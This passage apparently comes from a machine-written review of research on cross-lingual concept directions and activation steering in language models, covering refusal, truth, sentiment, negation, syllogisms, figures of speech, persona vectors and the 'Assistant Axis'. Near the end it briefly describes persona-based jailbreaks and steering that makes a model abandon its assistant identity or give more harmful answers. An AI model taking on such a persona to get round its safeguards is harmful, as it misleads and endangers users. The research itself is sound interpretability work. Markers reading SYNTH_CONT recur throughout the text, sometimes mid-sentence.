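The criterion favours transfer to languages with poor directions of their own, because a poor direction is easy to match. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, transfer succeeded in about 55% of cases when the source language had better recognition than the target, and in about 6% when it had worse recognition. For BLOOMZ-7B1, the figures were 68% and 33%. One-way transfer from English to Swahili may therefore mean that the Swahili direction is poor, rather than that the English direction works especially well in Swahili.

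Xu and colleagues also steered LLaMA2-chat and found that an English direction changed refusal in other languages almost as much as each language's own direction did.

### When the method fails in the language itself

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, found a sharper divide for truth and sentiment. They tested five Qwen and Gemma models in 16 languages, nine of which they class as low-resource. They used 1,496 true and false statements, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", and 1,000 positive and negative opinions of hotels. They also used Google Translate. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the last token's hidden state and used its weights as the direction, rather than a difference of means.

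In Qwen-1.8B, the German and French sentiment directions had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English direction in most layers. The similarities for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya typically stayed below 0.3. The directions for low-resource languages also had little similarity to one another, unlike those for the smaller languages in LLaMA2-chat.

The method may account for some of this. Each hidden state in Qwen-1.8B has 2,048 numbers, but Li and colleagues trained the sentiment probes on only 800 examples. When a probe has more weights than training examples, many different sets of weights can fit the data, so two probes can have a low cosine even if the underlying concept directions are alike.

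For several languages, the probes did not work at all. These are some of the accuracies on the statements about cities, where chance is 0.5:

| Language | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Burmese | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Hawaiian | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The amount of text in each language does not fully explain this order. In Qwen-7B, Hawaiian scores higher than Hindi, which has far more text on the web. The six languages at or below 0.5 all use South or Southeast Asian scripts. The three other low-resource languages, Hawaiian, Turkmen and Kazakh, use Latin or Cyrillic letters and score 0.65–0.67. The model may recognise city names more easily in those alphabets.

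The 0.39 for Tamil is too low to be guesswork, since guessing on about 300 test statements would seldom give less than 0.44. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes one way a classifier can score below chance. Its classifiers used only the wording of such statements, not hidden states. One of them memorised the labels of particular pairs of cities and countries, so it was right only 35% of the time on a version of the data with "not" inserted and every label reversed.

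Something similar could have happened in Tamil. If each city occurs in one true and one false statement, a probe that memorises the city's label from one of them will misclassify the other. Such a probe would have learned which city a statement is about instead of whether the statement is true. Its weights would not be a truth direction, so a low cosine with the English direction would not mean that the model represents truth differently in Tamil.

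The same problem affects studies of grammar. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes on the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B to detect subject–verb agreement errors, such as "the dogs barks", in 17 languages, and tested each language's probe on all the others. Accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. One possible interpretation is that the model represents grammar differently in distant languages.

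But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample, performed at or below chance in their own languages. Without these four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and distance explained 22% of the variation instead of 43%. Leaving them out also narrows the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself. Rahbar therefore concludes that this design cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes.

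A shortage of training examples for the probes does not seem to be the cause. Sixteen of the 17 languages had 180 examples each, and Basque, with 163, reached an accuracy of 0.755.

Results for grammar also vary between models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes in six languages and five models. In every model, fewer probes worked on another language than on the one they were trained on, but the size of the drop differed greatly. The evidence for a shared representation was clearest in Llama models, whose training explicitly included multilingual text.

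### Translated examples

Machine translation can distort the comparison. A translation that stays close to the English phrasing may make two languages' directions more alike than they would be for ordinary text. A poor translation may make them less alike by removing the contrast between positive and negative examples, for instance if it turns an insult into a neutral word.

Xu and colleagues argue that the noise is similar in all languages and so doesn't change the overall pattern. They also point out that English still stood apart in LLaMA2-chat-7B, even though translated text tends to resemble English. But machine translation is usually worse for low-resource languages, so translation errors could lower the cosines for the same languages in which the model itself may be weak.

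Some evidence suggests that machine translation is adequate where good systems exist. For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), professional translators translated TruthfulQA, the source of Xu and colleagues' truthfulness examples, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The study concludes that high-quality machine translation is an effective way to extend truthfulness tests to more languages. However, it tested models' answers rather than their concept directions, and its conclusion does not cover languages such as Chichewa, for which machine translation may be much worse.

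Even an accurate translation keeps the assumptions of the English original. Xu and colleagues note that some cultures connect duty mainly with individual responsibility and others with social obligations. A translated pair measures how the model represents the English dataset's idea of duty in another language, but speakers of that language may distinguish right from wrong differently.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that simple instructions to evaluate correctness significantly changed the geometry of truth directions, which also varied with the layer and the type of task. Li and colleagues put an instruction to judge the statement before each example and translated it along with the data, so an awkward translation could make two languages' directions look different. A comparison at a single layer could also miss agreement at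 other layers.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, had a language model write sentence pairs separately in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese instead of translating them. The two sentences in each pair differed only in negation, as in "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". Negation directions computed from 150 pairs per language in six models had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 between languages. This is substantial agreement, given that French puts two words around the verb where the other languages use one. All four languages have plenty of text, so the study does not show whether directions for low-resource languages would match as well without translation.

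The cosine also depends on the number of examples used to extract each direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) extracted a direction for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is from only nine short stories per language. The cosines were 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. With so few stories, the wording of each one strongly affects the average, and this noise lowers the cosine, as it did in Yoo and colleagues' repeated extractions.

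### Components common to many directions

Noise lowers a cosine, but a component that two directions have in common for some other reason raises it. Suppose that each direction consists of such a component and a remainder perpendicular to it. If the component makes up a share p of each direction's squared norm, and the remainders have a cosine of r, then

cos(v, w) = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.5, two directions have a cosine of 0.5 even if their remainders are unrelated.

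Xu and colleagues' directions seem to share a component of about this size. They compared the directions for different concepts within English, such as fairness and toxicity, and found average cosines of 0.49 to 0.56 in the three 7B models, far above the value for unrelated directions. This may be because all seven concepts contrast something good with something bad, so each direction partly represents approval in general.

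For the same concept in English and French, the average cosines were 0.92 to 0.95. Xu and colleagues compare these with the cosines for different concepts and take the difference as evidence that cosine similarity reflects the concept. The formula supports them here. With p = 0.5, a cosine of 0.95 means that the remainders, the parts that distinguish one concept from another, have a cosine of 0.9. With the same p, a cosine of 0.6 would mean that the remainders have a cosine of only 0.2, even though 0.6 might look like moderate agreement. A reader therefore needs a comparison between different concepts to tell how much of a cosine reflects the concept under study.

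A component shared across languages can be a single entry in the hidden state. In Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found that one entry of the negation directions was about 2,000 times as large as the median entry and accounted for 86–93% of the directions' squared norm. Setting it to zero lowered the average cosine between languages from 0.960 to 0.643. The formula gives nearly the same cosine as the original average, 0.96, when p is 0.89 and r is 0.643.

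Removing the entry hardly changed how well the directions steered the model. Nguyen and colleagues restored each direction to its original length and used it to add or remove negation while the model translated sentences. Success rates changed by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and by no more than two points for any pair of languages. Steering therefore worked almost equally well with cosines of 0.960 and 0.643.

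Such an entry can also make directions look more different than they are. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, its share of the squared norm varied from 0.2% to 52.7% between languages, and removing it raised the average cosine from 0.540 to 0.642. The Qwen and Llama models in the study had no comparable entry. Laurent and colleagues report cosines of 0.982–0.997 between each language's sentiment direction and a multilingual one in Gemma-3. An entry of this kind might have inflated those cosines, but their figures for Llama-3.2 are almost as high.

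### From similar angles to similar effects

As the imaginary language with weak separation showed, even an undistorted cosine does not determine how well a direction recognises a concept. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which examines judgements of truth in English and seven other languages, expresses this as a formula. Let t be the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, u the direction along which one scores them, and σ the spread of scores within each group. The separation is then

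separation = ‖t‖ cos(u, t) / σ

If the cosine is 0.05 and ‖t‖ is 100 times σ, the groups' averages are 5σ apart and the groups barely overlap. If ‖t‖ is only 10 times σ, the averages are 0.5σ apart and the groups overlap heavily.

The angle between the truth direction and the direction that the model's output depends on could not explain why the model succeeded in English but failed in other languages. When the researchers measured this angle, it was close to 90° in every language, including English, which is usual for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. An earlier version of their work had relied on the angle alone, attributing the failures to the two directions being almost perpendicular.

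Steering can still work when the match is imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues used the English negation direction on all four of their languages, with success rates of 48–100% for adding negation and 77–99% for removing it, depending on the model and language. Random directions of the same length almost never had either effect. The English direction also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, for which the researchers had extracted no directions. Success rates there were at least 85% in the three models they tested.

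Task-level vectors can also transfer well. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of selected model components over prompts with worked examples of labelling emotions. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states makes the model perform the task without examples. On German text, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 16.9 to 41.9 with a German vector and to 44.1 with an English one, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong labels. These vectors represent the task of labelling emotions rather than any particular emotion, and all five languages in the study are well resourced.

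Rahbar's grammar experiment included a wider range of languages. He added the direction from one language while the model processed sentences in another, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the grammatical version. The effect was larger than that of random directions in 223 of 272 combinations. On average, it was a little under half as large as when the direction came from the same language as the sentences.

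The experiment provides no reliable evidence that steering weakens with syntactic distance, although probe accuracy clearly fell. Steering's advantage over random directions seemed to shrink with distance, with p = 0.0006 if the 272 language pairs are treated as independent. But the pairs come from only 17 languages, each of which appears in 32 pairs. When Rahbar repeated the test by shuffling whole languages instead of individual pairs, p rose to 0.155.

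## Steering one language with a direction found in another

Negation and grammar are easy cases for transfer, since adding "not" or correcting a verb changes only a word or two. Making a model write several sentences in a particular mood is harder, because it must choose suitable words and stay in the language of the prompt. Laurent and colleagues tested this for sentiment in 11 languages, three of them low-resource (Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese). They used three base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

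### From word lists to steered text

Researchers usually extract sentiment directions from labelled sentences, such as reviews, but few languages have such data. Laurent and colleagues instead used the NRC-VAD lexicon, a list of English words that people rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). They used words rated above 0.8 as positive examples and words rated below 0.2 as negative ones. The lexicon's versions in other languages are automatic translations that keep the English ratings, even where speakers would rate a word differently.

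The researchers compared two directions in each model. The English direction came from English words only, and the pooled direction came from the words of all 11 languages together. They built and applied each one in five steps:

1. They ran each word or phrase through the model by itself and averaged the hidden states of its tokens at every layer.
2. They computed the difference of means between positive and negative words at each layer.
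3. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish positive from negative words and ranked the layers by how well it did. They then tried steering at all layers, at the best half and at the best five.
4. Within each chosen layer, they trained a set of decision trees on the same task and kept only the entries of the direction that the trees used. In preliminary tests without this step, the models produced gibberish even at low strengths.
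5. While the model generated text, they multiplied the remaining entries by the strength α and added them to the hidden state of the latest token.

The test used 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", which Google's Gemini wrote in English and translated. Each model continued every sentence twice, once with positive and once with negative steering, which gives 2,000 texts per language. GPT-4.1 classified the sentiment of each text, and the language identifier GlotLID determined its language. A text counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and was in the intended language.

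For each direction, the researchers used the same steering strength across all languages within a model. The strength was 0.5 for the English direction, while for the pooled direction it was 0.75 in Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 and 1.0 in Llama-3.2. They chose these values using a few languages, of which only Javanese was low-resource. They reported results from whichever layer option worked best in each language, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

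### Success in eleven languages

With the pooled direction, steering succeeded in these percentages of texts:

| Language | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 | 45.1 | 65.8 |
| German | 90.5 | 46.1 | 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.2 | 48.0 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 76.8 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 46.8 | 37.0 |
| Estonian | 77.8 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| Icelandic | 66.8 | 10.9 | 23.1 |
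| Basque | 60.7 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Hausa | 58.9 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 27.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

All three models did worst in the three low-resource languages. But the choice of model matters about as much as the language, since steering succeeded more often with Gemma-3 in Hausa than with Llama-3.2 in German.

Some texts would have counted as successes without steering, because a neutral sentence can have a cheerful or gloomy continuation by chance. Laurent and colleagues plotted the sentiment of unsteered texts but did not report their success rate. A smaller experiment with random interventions gives some idea of it. In Hausa with Gemma-3, steering succeeded in 56 of 100 texts, compared with 16 when the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen entries in the same layers. In Javanese with Qwen-3, the figures were 9 and 6, a difference that could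 easily be chance.

### Wrong sentiment or wrong language

A failed text may have the wrong sentiment, the wrong language or both. The appendices report each rate separately. Dividing the success rate by the share of texts in the right language shows how often steering worked when the model stayed in that language.

| Model and language | Right sentiment | Right language | Both | Right sentiment among texts in the right language |
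|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, English | 94.4 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 95 |
| Gemma-3, Basque | 61.9 | 95.2 | 60.7 | 64 |
| Gemma-3, Hausa | 64.4 | 90.1 | 58.9 | 65 |
| Gemma-3, Javanese | 62.7 | 64.5 | 37.9 | 59 |
| Gemma-3, Sundanese | 63.7 | 46.1 | 27.2 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2, English | 66.2 | 98.9 | 65.8 | 67 |
| Llama-3.2, Hausa | 16.2 | 75.7 | 9.6 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2, Javanese | 31.2 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 13 |
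| Llama-3.2, Sundanese | 25.9 | 47.9 | 5.9 | 12 |
| Qwen-3, Icelandic | 12.4 | 94.3 | 10.9 | 12 |

In Gemma-3, sentiment control was almost as good in Sundanese as in Basque when the text was in the right language. But more than half of the texts meant to be in Sundanese were not, so the overall success rate was less than half that for Basque. In Icelandic, Qwen-3 nearly always stayed in the language but seldom produced the intended sentiment.

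When Llama-3.2 was steered in Javanese, some of its texts were in other languages. The Javanese texts had the right sentiment 13% of the time, compared with about 41% for the others. The direction may control sentiment better in other languages, or steering may have affected some texts more than others, changing both their sentiment and their language.

Steering may not have caused the language failures. Laurent and colleagues did not report how often the unsteered models stayed in each language, but they attribute Qwen-3's failures in Javanese to the base model's difficulty writing it. A language identifier can also confuse related languages such as Javanese, Sundanese and Indonesian.

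GPT-4.1's sentiment labels are less reliable in Javanese than in English. A native speaker who checked 150 Javanese texts agreed with 78% of the labels, while one of the researchers agreed with 97% for 150 English texts. Of the 50 Javanese texts GPT-4.1 labelled positive, the speaker judged seven negative and seven neutral. These errors make the Javanese figures uncertain, but they are too small to explain a drop from 94% to 38%.

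### What pooling languages adds

Pooling the word lists helped most in languages with a moderate amount of text. In Gemma-3, it raised success from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 62.3% to 66.8% in Icelandic. In Qwen-3, it raised success in Indonesian from 42.9% to 46.8% but lowered it in Chinese from 53.4% to 48.0%.

The average effects were small. Across the four mid-resource languages, pooling added 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In the low-resource languages, it added 2.0 points in Gemma-3, but the changes in Qwen-3 (+0.3) and Llama-3.2 (−0.6) could be due to chance. In high-resource languages, pooling lowered results by about one point in each model.

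The pooled direction is also shorter than the English one, so its advantage might come from its length. Laurent and colleagues checked this for Hausa in Gemma-3, where pooling raised the success rate from 54.6% to 58.9%. When they scaled the English direction to the pooled direction's norm and applied it at the pooled direction's strength, the success rate was 56.1%. Also using the layers and entries chosen for the pooled direction raised it to 56.5%, which leaves 2.4 points of the gain for the direction itself. That difference was not statistically significant, but the corresponding rise for sentiment alone, from 61.4% to 64.4%, was.

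Even that remainder does not show that a mixture of languages is better than one, because the pooled list contains Hausa words and the improvement could come from those alone. Steering Hausa with a direction made only from Hausa words would test this, but the researchers did not try it. They extracted separate directions from German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese words to compare their norms and angles, but never steered with them, so the study cannot show whether a language's own direction would work better than a borrowed one.

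### The size mismatch

When Laurent and colleagues raised the steering strength to 1.0, many texts became non-words or constant repetition. For example, a Javanese continuation from Llama-3.2 became a long series of "I" and "Not". In languages other than English, the English direction often caused this at strengths of 0.75 and above, while the pooled direction was more stable.

The researchers' explanation is a mismatch in Gemma-3 between the norm of the pooled direction (about 5,000) and that of the direction extracted from Javanese words (about 2,000). The appendix shows that the second figure, which the study calls the "native Javanese norm", is the norm of this direction and not of Javanese hidden states. Adding the pooled direction at full strength would therefore push a Javanese hidden state about 2.5 times as far as the average difference between positive and negative Javanese words.

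Both figures cover all entries of the direction, but the part the researchers added was much smaller, with a norm of at most about 500.

The other models show a similar gap between languages. In Llama-3.2, the Chinese direction reaches a norm of about 24 and the English one is slightly lower, while the Javanese one stays below 5. In Qwen-3, the norms are about 1,150 for Chinese and below 200 for Javanese.

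As in the example of the imaginary languages, a direction can be short because the hidden states are small or because the separation is weak. Only in the first case would a steering vector as long as the English one clearly push the hidden states out of their usual range. Laurent and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe Javanese as occupying a compact region, but they did not report the norms of the hidden states.

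They also suggest that pooling shortens the direction because the languages' directions partly disagree. Their own cosines leave little room for this. If n directions have the same length and every pair has a cosine of c, their average is shorter by a factor of

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

The lowest reported cosine between English and Javanese is 0.912, in Qwen-3. If 11 directions of equal length all had this cosine with one another, their average would be only 4% shorter than each of them. The pooled direction is therefore probably shorter mainly because some of the directions in the average are themselves short.

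The mismatch may explain why texts collapse at high strengths, but most of the reported success rates come from lower strengths. The researchers chose these because they gave the highest success rates in a preliminary test. A single strength for all languages can still suit some of them poorly. Laurent and colleagues recommend adjusting the strength for each language, which would test their explanation directly, but they did not do so.

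### Similar angles, weak control

Close agreement in angle between two directions does not ensure control. The Javanese and pooled directions have a cosine of 0.970 in Llama-3.2 and 0.987 in Gemma-3, but steering in Javanese succeeded in 4.2% of texts in Llama-3.2 and 37.9% in Gemma-3. The English direction gave almost the same results, 4.7% and 37.8%.

These cosines cover every entry of the directions and are averaged over all layers, but the intervention changed only the entries that the decision trees had selected. In the middle layer that the researchers examined in each model, the entries selected for the English and pooled directions overlapped by at most 34% (the number selected for both divided by the number selected for either). Two directions can therefore have a high cosine and still differ in the few entries used for steering.

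The high cosines might partly reflect something other than sentiment. If negative words tend to be rarer than positive ones and split into more tokens, every language's direction would include that difference. The random controls show that the selected entries affect sentiment, at least in Hausa and Javanese, but they don't test the rest of the direction.

Laurent and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between models, none of which they tested by changing the supposed cause:

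- They attribute the weak control in Llama-3.2 to its small norms and to a sentiment direction that hardly changes in norm after the first layer, which they think makes the model numerically rigid.
- They explain the loss from pooling in Chinese by Qwen-3's specialisation in Chinese and English.
- They suggest that Gemma-3 benefits from a better vocabulary for splitting words into tokens.

The explanation for Llama-3.2 is doubtful because a model with small hidden states also has a short sentiment direction, so the push can be just as large relative to the hidden states. Models of this type also rescale hidden states before each layer uses them. Comparing Llama-3.2 with Gemma-3 would require the size of the push relative to the hidden states in each model, not just the norms of the directions.

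### Syllogistic reasoning

To judge a syllogism, a model only has to give a verdict, so the task avoids most of the difficulty of writing in a low-resource language. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Models often accept believable conclusions that don't follow. For example, "All celestial bodies are stars" and "Some planets are celestial bodies" do not imply "No planets are stars", although that statement is true.

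The researchers used 24 logical forms and had GPT-4 translate the English examples into nine languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. They trained a linear classifier on hidden states from English to predict whether an argument is valid. They also computed the average hidden state of valid English arguments and of invalid ones, using only cases that the model had judged correctly. For a new argument with hidden state a, the classifier chooses a class, and the simplest method moves the hidden state towards that class's average, C:

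a′ = a + α(C − a)

The researchers used α = 1, so a cancels and a′ = C, which means the method replaces the hidden state with the English average for "valid" or "invalid". This differs from adding one fixed direction to every example, because the classifier has already selected the answer and the intervention only has to make the model output it.

The table compares accuracy before and after this intervention in four of the six models. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The middle column is an average over German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese.

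| Model | English | Six other high-resource languages | Swahili, Bengali and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 → 97.3 | 64.9 → 88.7 | 66.0 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 → 89.6 | 68.6 → 88.1 | 64.9 → 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 87.4 | 57.5 → 84.5 | 58.1 → 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 → 92.5 | 60.5 → 79.1 | 58.8 → 56.6 |

The benefit is large in all the high-resource languages and much smaller in the other three. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose in Swahili but fell in Bengali and Telugu. (The Gemma-2 average is less certain, because Maraia and colleagues list the same 72.70% for Bengali and Telugu after steering, which is also the model's unsteered accuracy in English. This may be a copying error.)

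Most of the loss seems to come from the classifier. When it chose the right class, the four models gave the right answer at least 97% of the time on average across the non-English languages. But the classifier's accuracy fell outside English, from 97% to 87% in Qwen-2.5 and from 93% to 81% in Mistral. The English averages can therefore control the verdict in other languages, but the English boundary between valid and invalid arguments fits those languages less well. The boundary may be at the wrong angle, or the scores may be shifted, which a new threshold for each language would largely correct.

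More complex interventions were less reliable. Maraia and colleagues trained neural networks to convert the hidden state of an ordinary syllogism into that of an abstract version, such as "all X are Y". In Qwen-2.5, one of these networks scored 75.8% in Swahili, compared with 67.8% for the simple method. In Mistral, the same type of network led to the right answer in 92% of the cases that the classifier got right in English, but only 48% in other languages. A linear version reached 82% in English and 76% in other languages, which suggests that the network had learned details specific to English. In Llama-3.1, all versions failed even in English.

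The researchers also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering with the simple method raised it by only about 2%. But they tested only English and the six other high-resource languages, so steering could still harm prediction in Swahili, Bengali or Telugu.

### Figures of speech

Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm are harder to transfer in principle, because each language expresses them in its own way. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, studied these figures in English, Chinese, German, Spanish, Italian and Bengali, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For most combinations of language and figure, they computed the difference of means between 500 figurative examples and 500 literal image captions. They then asked a model to continue new captions, using a prompt that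 didn't mention figures of speech, and another model judged whether the intended figure appeared.

To correct for the size of hidden states, the method scales every direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the average norm of the model's hidden states on prompts in the target language. A language with small hidden states therefore gets a proportionally smaller steering vector.

Directions from other languages raised the rate of the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure. The rate rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in six. German and Bengali responded very differently as target languages. The table also includes results from prompts that simply asked for the figure.

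| Model and target language | Unsteered | Directions from other languages | Direction from the same language | Request in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, German | 7.8 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, German | 24.4 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 99.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, Bengali | 8.3 | 13.3 | 20.6 | 61.1 |

In all four models, the direction found in Bengali steered Bengali text better than directions found in other languages. But in Qwen3-8B even the Bengali direction had little effect, and a direct request produced the figure of speech much less often than in German. The model seems to have difficulty writing figurative Bengali whether it is steered or asked directly. The steering strength already matched the size of Bengali hidden states, so a simple size mismatch cannot explain the weak control.

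In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, compared with 6.7 points for German directions, even though Bengali output itself hardly responded to steering. Bengali text therefore yields a usable direction, which suggests that the failure occurs in the late layers, where the model turns concepts into words. Each language's examples came from different datasets, so another possible explanation is that the Bengali examples contrasted more clearly with the captions.

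Liu and colleagues also pooled languages, and their test is cleaner than the one for sentiment because they left out the target language. Let v be the target language's own direction and m the average direction of the other languages, both of length 1. They split v into a part along m and a remainder:

r = v − (v · m)m

They scaled r back to length 1 and steered with m and r separately. The pooled direction m did at least as well as the native direction in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder r did worse in all 24. Much of the steering effect therefore comes from the component common to the languages. In Bengali, however, m did worse than the native direction in every model. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the rate of the intended figure from 1.1% to 0.2%.

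Part of what the languages share may be a literary style rather than a particular figure of speech. Image captions are plain descriptions, so any figurative text differs from them in genre and tone. Liu and colleagues tested this in English and Chinese by pooling directions for the wrong figures, such as idiom, irony and sarcasm when the target was metaphor. The wrong directions raised the rate by 6.7 points and the right ones by 9.2, so nearly three-quarters of the effect did not depend on choosing the right figure.

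Metaphor seems to have its own direction that transfers between English and Chinese. A small test with Qwen3-8B used 50 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". Steering with a direction from English pairs raised the rate of metaphor in Chinese from 49% to 83%, and a direction from Chinese pairs raised it in English from 30% to 83%. Both are high-resource languages, and there was no such test in Bengali.

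In Qwen3-8B, steering with a direction from another language also raised the share of texts that the judge rated mostly or wholly incoherent, from 1.5% to 20.9%. Even so, the share with both the intended figure and acceptable coherence rose from 8.5% to 17.9%.

### Which concepts transfer best

The four figures of speech allow the fairest comparison between concepts, because Liu and colleagues used the same models and method for all of them. Steering increased metaphor the most in percentage points, but metaphor was also the most common before steering. Odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, account better for this difference in starting rates.

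| Figure | Unsteered | Steered with another language's direction | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2 | 49.4 | 17.2 | 2.1 |
| Idiom | 5.8 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Irony | 2.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

By this measure, metaphor and idiom transferred equally well, and irony transferred better than both. The difference between the measures fits Shafran and Geva's account of steering, in which steering changes a word's probability less if the word was unlikely to begin with. The account also fits the difference between languages in Qwen3-32B, where borrowed directions raised the rate from 8.3% to 20.0% in Italian and from 0.9% to 2.6% in Bengali. The odds rose almost threefold in both languages, although the Bengali rate rose by less than two percentage points. This pattern does not hold in Qwen3-8B, where borrowed directions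 lowered the Bengali rate. Rates near 1% are also sensitive to errors by the judge.

Style in a broader sense can transfer too. Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, steered models answering difficult questions to change the language of the answers and control their style across languages. They found that several design choices affected how well this worked.

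Comparisons between the studies are less certain because each uses different models, languages and definitions of success. For syllogisms, a classifier picks the verdict and the model only has to state it. For negation, a small change to a translation is enough. Sentiment requires a suitable continuation in the right language, and figures of speech require one that the model may rarely write unprompted. The evidence fits the idea that transfer is easiest when the model already produces the intended output fairly often and needs few words to express it. To separate these factors from the effect of the concept itself, researchers would have to steer several concepts in the same model and low-resource language. They would need a direction found in that language for each concept, and a steering strength suited to the language. Persona traits would be a harder test because they have to show throughout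 an answer.

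## The assistant persona and character traits across languages

A character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter, affects a whole answer rather than a single word. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found concept directions for such traits, which they call persona vectors, and used them to monitor and steer models. To extract a persona vector, researchers instruct a model to show the trait and ask it questions, then ask the same questions with an instruction not to show it, and take the difference of means between the two sets of answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, and one of its questions for evil is about finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

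A trait can take several forms. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides evil into harm as a means to an end, attacks after a challenge to one's ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. It found that persona vectors change most in early training and that differences in their geometry correspond to different versions of the persona. The study compares stages of training, but the same could hold for languages. If a model's evil persona is more sadistic in one language than in another, the two persona vectors will point in different directions even if there is no measurement error.

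Persona directions may also encode a good deal of style. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traced persona control to a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. These heads mainly affect style and change factual content little. Steering only these heads still controlled the persona and damaged the text's coherence much less than steering the whole hidden state.

### The Assistant Axis

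A chatbot also has a default persona, the helpful assistant that its developers train it to play. To find a direction for it, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each role came with five instructions and 240 questions, which gives 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in role, partly in role or not in role at all. The average hidden state of a role's fully role-played answers is its role vector. The researchers also asked the questions without a role, and defined the Assistant Axis as

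axis = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

A high score on this axis means that the model is close to its default state.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that work by giving the model a persona.

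In ordinary conversations, scores also stay high when the user asks for help with code, but fall when the user discusses emotional problems or asks about the model's own awareness. In a separate test, a lower score in one answer was correlated with a higher rate of harmful answers in the next turn (r = 0.39–0.52). But the axis does not measure harmfulness, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

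### One axis for each of 31 languages

Lu and colleagues studied the axis only in English. Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in Qwen3-32B for English and 30 other languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. To keep the translations consistent, they had GPT-5.6 Sol translate each text into all 30 languages in a single call. A judge rated role-play from 0 to 3, and only answers rated 3 counted towards the role vectors. The smaller sample barely changed the English axis, which had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one.

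At layer 32, halfway through the model, the cosines with the English axis average 0.743 and range from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish). The table gives averages for the 11 high-resource, 10 medium-resource and 9 low-resource languages. It also includes a second representation of the assistant, a persona vector that contrasts the assistant with five roles very unlike it.

| Languages | Cosine with English, Assistant Axis | Cosine with English, persona vector | Norm of persona vector | Role-play answers rated 3 |
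|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.846 | 0.918 | 17.47 | 82.4% |
| Medium-resource | 0.777 | 0.860 | 13.12 | 68.4% |
| Low-resource | 0.577 | 0.713 | 8.85 | 37.9% |

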